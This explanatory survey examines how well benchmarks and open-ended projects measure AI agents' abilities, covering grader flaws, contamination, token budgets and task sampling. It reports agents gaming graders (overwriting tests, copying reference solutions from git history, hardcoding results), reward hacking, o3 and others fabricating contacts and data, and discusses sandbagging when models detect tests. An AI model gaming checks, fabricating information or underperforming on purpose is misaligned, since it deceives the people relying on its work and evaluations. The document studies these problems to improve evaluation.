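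Benchmarks often failed to measure what their designers intended. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark covered a wide range of demands on its intended abilities and made low demands on others. None of the 20 did both. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but only its demands on attention, the ability to find the relevant details in a text, were both high and varied enough. An evaluator who assumes that a benchmark measures the component it is named after may therefore diagnose the wrong weakness.

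Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using the demand ratings of questions and the model's past results. Average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but reached 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. Demand ratings therefore seem to transfer better to unfamiliar tasks than patterns in the wording of questions do.

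Good prediction doesn't confirm that the 18 dimensions are separate abilities. In the 2025 version, Zhou and colleagues report that six of them predicted success almost as well as the full set. The method has also had little testing on agents. The questions were text, with almost no interaction, and the strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1. The scale for length can help distinguish a hard task from one that just has many easy steps, but it doesn't measure whether an agent can recover from an error along the way.

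### What the general factor might be

One explanation for the general factor is that a single underlying ability governs a model's performance on very different tasks. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" possibility. If it is right, almost any sufficiently hard set of narrow tests could predict success on a whole task, and improving a model in one area would improve it everywhere. Narrow tests would be much less useful for diagnosis, because most apparent strengths and weaknesses would be noise.

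Another possibility, which Epoch calls "contingent", is that the abilities are separate but improve together. Larger models train on more of everything, and developers pay for training data in coding, mathematics and many other fields at once. This fits the Claudiness component and the fact that Anthropic's models were especially good at agentic coding but not at advanced mathematics. If so, narrow tests can find real weaknesses in areas a developer has neglected, and a general score would predict success on whole tasks only as long as those tasks depend on skills developers have worked on.

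Epoch suggests testing these explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual. If scores still follow the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual, because they don't know what the models were trained on. A more direct test would be to train a model to improve one skill and see whether unrelated skills improve too.

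The factor could also result partly from having too few independent models. Many rows in these tables are successive versions from the same few developers, and newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released at the same time, but both improve steadily. If release date accounts for three-quarters of the variance in each, their correlation across the whole table will be 0.75. Epoch notes in its analysis of benchmark correlations that wide gaps between release dates help explain high correlations on tests such as METR's time horizon. The close fit between the Capabilities Index and the time horizon is therefore weaker evidence for comparing two models released in the same month.

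Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the trend over time from every score. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for the change ranged from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. Counting each base model only once didn't remove the factor either. Time probably explains some of the factor but not all of it. Models released together may still differ in size and in how long they reason, which could raise or lower many scores at once even if no single ability underlies them.

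To the extent that the factor is an artefact, a high correlation between coding and browsing scores is poor evidence that a model good at one will be good at the other. An evaluator choosing between current models would do better to compare their scores on the skills the job needs and to test them on the job itself.

Factor analysis can only detect abilities on which models differ. The ADeLe Team, which developed the demand scales, points out that an ability nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, explains almost none of the variance and won't appear as a factor. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero on long-term memory. If every model in a table scored zero, memory would not correlate with any other score, even if its absence were the main reason they all failed at long projects.

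## What narrow graded tests miss and distort

Short, automatically graded tests are cheap enough to repeat many times. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in 21,730 runs. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. The same money would pay for about 40 attempts at the App Store project, at $991 each.

Chance affects scores less when there are many runs. If an agent solves 60% of 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If it completes 6 of 10 runs on a cyber range, the margin is about 30 points.

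Evaluators can also change one thing at a time, because every agent gets the same task, starting state and grader. For the leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of them. On one set of web tasks, one agent cost about nine times as much as another ($1,577 versus $171), though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Establishing results like these would take a great many App Store projects.

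### How common the faults are

These advantages matter little if the score doesn't measure what evaluators think it does. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Twelve percent took all their questions from readily available data, which can bias a test in ways its designers don't notice. For example, questions from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't show how well the model handles larger numbers.

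Agent benchmarks have further problems because they need a working environment and have to grade free-form results. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader shows that the agent did the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks the paper examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

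Some graded tests have had large flaws. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the grader checks that the booking hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than a GPT-4o agent did. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing the work.

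Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, not a random sample, so seven in ten does not estimate the rate for agent benchmarks in general. But people rely most on the scores from popular benchmarks. Many of the faults can be fixed. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, gave credit for one kind of attack if a certain command appeared in the database log, whether or not the command had run. Correcting this and a second fault reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

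### Passing the tests and fixing the program

Even a sound set of tests checks only part of what a software project needs. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests the human developer had written. It passed those tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

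METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions to see whether the project could accept them without substantial extra work. None was good enough. Each had at least three of five kinds of fault:

| Fault | 4 submissions that passed the tests | 11 submissions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 75% | 89% |
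| Errors in formatting or data types | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

Submissions that passed the tests tended to get the main function right, but passing had little connection with the other four criteria. METR estimated that someone would need 26 minutes on average to finish a submission that had passed, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task. But only four of the reviewed submissions had passed. None of the four was acceptable, though with so few, the true share of passing submissions that are acceptable could be as high as 53%. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

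In a larger study that METR published in March 2026, four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. To check how strict and consistent they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

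METR corrected for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate would be 50%. After the correction, automatic test scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than acceptance rates, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some broke other code or failed to solve the problem, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good patches from agents as often as good patches from people. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the projects.

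METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer objects. It therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. But the study does show that a SWE-bench score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's bug reports unaided. The gap also seemed to be growing by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence was weak and mostly disappeared when METR included only the leading model at each date.

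METR kept the tasks and patches the same and changed only the judge, so the 24-point gap reflects a flaw in automatic grading rather than the narrowness of the tasks. Maintainers often disagreed with the test results even though the tasks were small, with original human patches that changed about 17 lines of code on average.

### Training on similar tasks

A fixed format and scoring rule also let developers raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, as happened with the ARC-AGI puzzles. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to remove this advantage by giving every model practice before the test. They trained each model on one question with its answer, then on the benchmark's other questions without answers, rewarding it when its answer agreed with the majority of its attempts.

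Before this practice, versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math that developers had trained further for mathematical reasoning beat the original by an average of 27 percentage points. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, so much of the apparent gain in reasoning seems to have been familiarity with the task. One exception, a model trained on the answers of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. The experiment shows how two models with the same underlying ability can get very different scores, though it used small models and mathematics questions, and familiarity may matter less in agents' work.

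### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination, where a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training, is a more direct problem. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its bug reports and their solutions are public. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers check 1,699 of the original tasks and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would no longer report scores on the Verified version.

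One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. In one case, the tests passed only if the agent had created a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for repairs to bugs that the agent hadn't been told about.

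These roughly 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it needed to add a parameter that the bug report didn't ask for, and its reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the program.

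OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns to look for other signs of memorization. All three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. Recent gains on the benchmark could therefore come from memorized answers, including answers to unfair tasks.

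The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one task. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's finding about faulty tests, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are more likely. An agent's patch can also be wrong even if the tests are unfair.

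Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects to measure how much familiarity raises scores. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. A component called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The disguise lowered the success rates of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. To check that it didn't simply make the tasks harder, they also disguised tasks newer than the models. Success rates on those tasks didn't fall, although the agents took more steps. Familiarity therefore explains a substantial part of the scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the agents kept most of their success when the projects were disguised.

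Contamination may inflate scores more on longer tasks. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded tasks with signs of contamination, the scores of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified fell by less than a tenth on tasks that take a person under an hour, and by more than a fifth on tasks that take one to four hours. Evaluators would naturally use the longest tasks to estimate how an agent would do on a larger project, but the scores on those tasks may be the most inflated.

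*SWE Atlas* (2026) rewrites the problem statements and compares successful solutions with the originals to look for copying. It also reports that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for memorised problems and left them out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and where contamination was rarer. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

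OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. An agent that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may be unfinished solutions, because some of the broken tasks had tests too incomplete to reject them. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for testing models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that older benchmark as flawed.

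### Unearned passes

An agent can also find the answer during the run or exploit the grader. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs that had passed on five agent benchmarks. Language models read each log and recorded a violation only if it showed three things: a specific way of getting around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an effect or intended effect on the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose steeply from older to newer models and then fell:

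| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The agents most often found the reference solution in the project's git history, the record of past changes. These rates depend on how the evaluator set up the environment as well as on the model, and Luo and colleagues didn't standardise access to the history or the internet. The highest rate they report on Terminal-Bench is about 13%.

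A pass with a violation gives no evidence that the agent has the skill, but the agent may still have it. Fable 5 had violations on 36 tasks. Fable 5.1, a closely related model, passed 24 of those tasks, at least 20 of them without a violation.

Blocking one route to an answer may not be enough. After one of Luo and colleagues' repairs, the recorded method stopped working, but agents could still get the same information another way. The researchers therefore recommend running new agents on every repaired task and reading the logs again. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer doing much of this before publishing its scores. The developer found leaks in all four of the agent benchmarks it used, removed the git history where necessary, and checked its runs for cheating.

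Such weaknesses are widespread. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that an automated audit found ways to cheat on almost every task in nine of ten agent benchmarks. The audit shows that cheating is possible, but someone has to read the logs to find out how often agents actually do it.

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks for shortcuts and other problems. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. The researchers separately found that the instructions in τ-bench's official scaffold included questions from the benchmark, so they had to discard the results from that scaffold after paying for the runs.

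The logs also recorded differences between failures that received the same score. An agent that gives no answer scores zero, and so does one that fails the task and leaks a customer's credit card details. For a company deciding whether to use an agent, the leak is far worse.

### Scores that are too low

Some faults make agents look less capable than they are. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, relied on live websites that later changed. Zhu and colleagues found that these changes had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 percentage points. In the leaderboard's logs, agents had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, but an evaluator who attributes every such failure to lack of skill will underestimate the agents. Counting refusals, such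 as those by some models in RepliBench, as lack of skill has the same effect.

A more systematic cause is the limit on how many tokens an agent may use. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed up to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, as in AISI's earlier work. On two software benchmarks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

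Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed token limit affects them first. A fixed limit can also hide progress, because newer models gain more from a higher one. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimates that the best current models can complete cyber tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million, the estimate is about 14 hours, and the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper.

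Whether a published score is too low depends on how generous its budget already was. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared typical published budgets with larger ones, averaging the gains over six models:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
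| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gain little here because some evaluators already allow many millions of tokens. Evaluators that allow less than a million could be reporting scores that are much too low. The FrontierMath result is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems.

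Part of the gain also comes from extra guesses. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any was right. In half the runs, they told the agent whether each answer was correct, feedback that agents seldom get in real work. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A large budget can therefore reveal ability that a small one hides, but it can also let an agent get credit when it couldn't tell which of its answers was right.

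Large budgets make these tests more expensive, which reduces one of their main advantages. Cheaper runs may be enough for some purposes. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, although the full evaluation allowed 50 million tokens per run. It was still hard to predict which new tasks a model would solve with the larger budget.

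### Long tasks with automatic graders

Making tasks longer doesn't remove the problems of automatic grading. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long programming tasks. When it came out in June, no agent succeeded more than 30% of the time, but its developers still had to check all 1,300 runs for attempts to bypass the grader. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, has a similar audit. The audit counts an attempt to cheat only when its purpose is clear from the agent's commands, because models differ in how much of their reasoning is visible.

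Access to the grader may affect reward hacking more than task length does. Luo and colleagues cite an analysis that found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. This may be because agents could see the scoring function in RE-Bench. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) separates the agent from the grading in its long research tasks. The agent can't access the final test data, a separate agent calculates the score with the benchmark's standard program, and another agent checks each log for signs of cheating.

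Better grading doesn't make a narrow task broader. METR's first study used only tasks with developer-written tests, and METR notes that such tasks may be more clearly defined than most. OpenAI points out that the bug reports in SWE-bench often came out of long discussions between maintainers and contributors. The benchmark gives the agent the report without the discussion. Even if an expert graded every patch perfectly, the score wouldn't show whether the agent can work out what a user wants, ask a maintainer about an unclear request, or respond when the maintainer rejects its first attempt.

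## What open-ended evaluations miss and distort

Open-ended evaluations put agents in situations that graded tests leave out, such as bargaining with a customer or working for weeks from notes they wrote themselves. *Emergence World* (2026), which runs agents continuously in a simulated world, concludes that intelligence over long periods is a different construct from intelligence on short tasks. Three real projects show what long runs can reveal, and how hard it is to identify the missing skill when a run goes wrong.

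### A compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler from scratch. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used. Short coding tests had provided little evidence that agents could keep a project of this size coherent.

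Late in the project, new features and bug fixes often broke working code. For one type of processor, the agents couldn't make some of Linux's start-up code small enough, so their compiler uses GCC, an established compiler, for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix these and other faults, mostly without success, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

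Lattner (2026), a compiler specialist, read the compiler's source code and found a competent textbook design, but with several choices that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than handling C programs in general. Regehr (2026), another specialist, discusses trials with randomly generated programs, in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. Lattner takes the flaws as a sign that current AI systems struggle to generalise. But the agents relied on tests to judge their progress, and Carlini himself warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem if the tests are not nearly perfect. The agents may have been unable to write a more general compiler, or they may have done what the tests rewarded. Repeating the project with random programs among the tests would help to distinguish between these explanations.

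### A shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, called Project Vend, had no test suite. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and did not accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. It also said it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

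Anthropic blamed a lack of tools, poor memory and training that had made the model too eager to please. For the second phase, it introduced newer models, a customer database, a record of each item's cost, a procedure for quoting prices and a second agent to act as chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The improvement fits the diagnosis but doesn't show which change was responsible, and customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

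A single measure can be misleading. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. An evaluator who counted only discounts might have concluded that the agents had learned to refuse customers' requests.

In 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by another agent, Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff, but it made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. It later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. A visitor who tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie failed to get a discount, according to Axios' *We visited San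 Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Claudius would probably have agreed to one, but a single visitor's experience is weak evidence that the newer agent has overcome this problem.

The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Backlund of Andon Labs has suggested that Luna can do each of the shop's tasks individually but may lack something more strategic. That may be right, but the losses alone don't show it, because new shops with human managers often lose money too, and nobody ran a comparable shop alongside this one.

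### A village

AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat, then sets them a new goal every few weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 19 models and 16 goals. With people helping in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park.

The failures that wasted the most time spread from one agent to others or from one day to the next. OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts, the other agents treated it as real, and the group lost more than eight hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks acting as if it were trapped, when it was misclicking. Tekofsky attributes such behaviour partly to weak control of graphical interfaces and partly to memory. Gemini had recorded earlier misclicks as software faults, so it treated later ones as faults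 too. But each model ran as a single copy with one memory, so Tekofsky can't say whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have done the same.

*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports Kozobarich's observations of the Village as an outsider. Agents there regularly summarise their memories, and Kozobarich found that the summaries often kept a conclusion but left out the doubts attached to it. Other agents then treated the conclusion as settled. Kozobarich attributes many of the failures to the group rather than to any one agent. Tekofsky reports that in a few trials, a single agent pursuing one of the Village's goals typically did about as well as the whole group. This is some evidence that working together added little, but it doesn't show why.

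### Few runs and changing conditions

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations have serious limitations, and they respond to most of them. For example, when each agent gets only a few runs, chance can affect the results more than skill does. They reply that the aim is to find an agent's upper bound, and they recommend reporting success rates over many attempts where that is affordable.

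A single success shows that an agent can complete a task, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would do so. Even if the agent succeeded on its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 2.5%. Selective reporting weakens this evidence further. An agent with a 5% chance of completing each of 20 projects has a 64% chance of completing at least one, and people are most likely to hear about the projects it completes.

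Conditions also change between runs. In 2026, AI Village repeated its charity fundraiser with better models and a similar number of hours, but the agents raised only $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) explains that most donors in 2025 had been following the project, and that fewer people followed it in 2026. People could no longer join the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty. Judged by the money raised, the agents would seem to have become much less skilled.

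Kapoor and colleagues accept this lack of standard conditions because they think standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic. They recommend publishing the logs so that others can check the analysis. The logs can show what the agents did in 2026, but not how much they would have raised from the audience of 2025. *AIvilization v0* (2026), a study of a simulated society, deals with this problem by comparing versions of its agents in small experiments with identical tasks and starting conditions. It uses its public deployment only to describe what happened there.

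### Help from people and the internet

When people help an agent, it is hard to tell whose skill produced the result. Kapoor and colleagues would allow help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, though someone still has to decide which obstacles those are. They would also require evaluators to record when, why and how they helped.

Carlini's 16 agents got stuck trying to compile the Linux kernel because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then built a test system that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could work on a different bug. He says he put most of his effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. Because a person worked out how to divide the hardest part of the job among the agents, the compiler they wrote is poor evidence that they could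 have organised the project alone.

Comparing how agents perform with and without human help is more informative than recording the help they received. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, researchers asked two agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both resorted to reward hacking when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

An agent can also get help from the internet. In AI Village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. The help available online grows over time, so a run next year won't be comparable with one today. Kapoor and colleagues point out that cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, since anyone doing the actual job would use it.

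Carlini's agents had no internet access, but Lattner says the code of two established compiler systems, GCC and LLVM, was clearly in the model's training data. The agents' compiler is now public, so a later agent with internet access could copy it.

### Judging the result

Anyone could see that the compiler had built a working copy of Linux, but only specialists recognised that it would fail on many other programs. Kapoor and colleagues accept that expert judgment is expensive and limits who can run these evaluations, but argue that experts notice partial successes and fragile workarounds that automated scores miss. Experts can do this only if they examine the work, and Kapoor and colleagues found that many published accounts come only from the people who ran the experiment.

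Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a careful review may miss something important. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs and having a second agent watch for problems during the run. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. That count is a minimum, because agents also made false claims without first saying they would. For example, o3 would fill gaps with invented data and later treat the data as real. Research on failure attribution found that even people who read a whole log often disagree about which step caused a failure.

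Experts can also disagree because they are judging different things. Kapoor and colleagues give this as one reason for the sharply divided reactions to Carlini's compiler and to a web browser that hundreds of agents built for the software company Cursor. Both projects are impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but they are less impressive as usable software. One user complained that the compiler could not compile "hello world", a very simple program, without extra setup.

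Specifying the construct in advance, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, would prevent some arguments but wouldn't guarantee that the task measures it. If Carlini had announced a test of sustained teamwork, people could still have disagreed about whether the agents passed, given who solved the problem of the shared bug.

### When the agent knows it is a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and may behave differently as a result. Realistic conditions don't necessarily prevent this. By late 2025, agents in AI Village often assumed they were in training or a test, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as a day "in this simulation".

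Kapoor and colleagues told their App Store agent about the evaluation because they thought that hiding it from capable models was becoming impractical. They also thought that awareness mattered less in a test of capability than in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). A model might behave well in an alignment test only because it knows it is being tested, but an agent that completes a task has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test.

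The argument holds for success but not for failure. Suppose a model tries with probability q, and succeeds with probability p when it tries. If it never succeeds without trying, then:

$$P(\text{success})=q\,p$$

An agent that always tries and succeeds 30% of the time gets the same results as one that succeeds 90% of the time when it tries but tries in only a third of its runs. If the second agent fails on purpose because it recognises the test, it may do far better in real use. A single failed run gives the evaluator almost no evidence of how often the agent tries or how often it succeeds when it does.

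Deliberate failure, or sandbagging, would undermine evaluations meant to give early warning. A success gives that warning even if the agent detected the test, but a deliberate failure would prevent it, and people might take the failure as reassurance. AISI found no evidence that models sandbag spontaneously, but its tests of sandbagging monitors suggest that deliberate failures on long tasks would be hard to detect.

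Evaluation awareness can also affect how an agent succeeds. The App Store agent may have invented a phone number because requests for help counted against it, so its log is weaker evidence of how it would handle missing information when such requests aren't penalized. Evaluators who use a successful run to assess component capabilities therefore have more reason to worry about awareness than those who only want to know whether the agent can finish the task.

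### Task sampling in human testing

Educational researchers studied the problem of drawing conclusions from a few realistic tasks long before AI agents existed. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Baxter and Gao, 1993) analysed tests in which schoolchildren carried out practical investigations, such as finding out which paper towel absorbs the most water. Raters largely agreed about how well a child had done, but a child who did well on one investigation often did badly on another, so the choice of task was the main source of error. Scores also depended on the method, for example whether an observer watched the child work or the child did the investigation on a computer.

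The researchers used generalisability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. Applied to agents, it treats the score of agent a on run r of task t as a sum:

$$X_{atr}=\mu+\nu_a+\nu_t+\nu_{at}+\varepsilon_{atr}$$

Here μ is the overall average, νₐ is how much better or worse the agent is than others across all tasks, and νₜ is how easy the task is for everyone. The term νₐₜ is the agent's particular strength or weakness on that task, and ε is the variation from run to run. If every agent attempts the same n tasks m times each, the reliability of a comparison between agents is:

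$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{at}}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{nm}}$$

Each σ² is the variance of one of the terms. The result is called the generalisability coefficient. It is roughly the correlation to expect between the original and new scores if the evaluator repeated the evaluation with a different random set of n tasks. A common standard is 0.8.

Extra runs reduce only the last term in the denominator, whereas extra tasks reduce the last two. Suppose the variance is 1 for general differences between agents, 3 for strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, and 2 for repeated runs:

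| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs per agent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 45 | 1 | 45 | 0.90 |

An evaluator who ran one project twenty times would learn a lot about that project but little about which agent is better in general. Even unlimited runs of that project would raise the coefficient only to 0.25. Running twenty different projects once each would reach the usual standard. Those twenty runs would cost about $20,000 per agent at the App Store project's price of about $1,000 a run, and about $400,000 at the compiler's price.

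Evaluators need more tasks if the agents are similar. With a variance between agents of 0.25 instead of 1, it would take 80 tasks to reach 0.8. Evaluators also need more tasks to estimate an agent's average score across all such tasks than to compare it with other agents, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks also adds error to the estimate.

When each child does each task only once, researchers can't separate a weakness at that task from a bad day. Shavelson, Ruiz-Primo and Wiley (1999) used data from children who had repeated the tasks and found that much of what had looked like a task effect was inconsistency from one occasion to the next.

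### The exercise effect

Employers met a related problem in assessment centres, where job candidates go through several exercises, such as a group discussion and a simulated inbox. Assessors rate the same traits, such as leadership and planning, in each exercise. If the ratings measured those traits, a candidate's planning scores should have been similar across exercises. Sackett and Dreher (1982), in *Constructs and Assessment Center Dimensions*, studied centres at three organisations and found that ratings depended more on the exercise than on the trait. Different traits rated in the same exercise correlated more strongly than the same trait rated in different exercises.

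Later researchers disagreed about how much of this was error. Lievens and Conway (2001) reanalysed 34 studies and found that traits and exercises accounted for about the same amount of variance. Traits accounted for more when assessors rated fewer of them or were psychologists. Lance (2008), in *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To*, argued that the exercise effect was mostly real, because people perform differently in different situations. Jackson and colleagues (2016) used generalisability theory to separate the possible influences on the ratings of 698 candidates. Traits directly explained at most about 1% of the variance, while nearly all the reliable variance came from general performance and the exercises.

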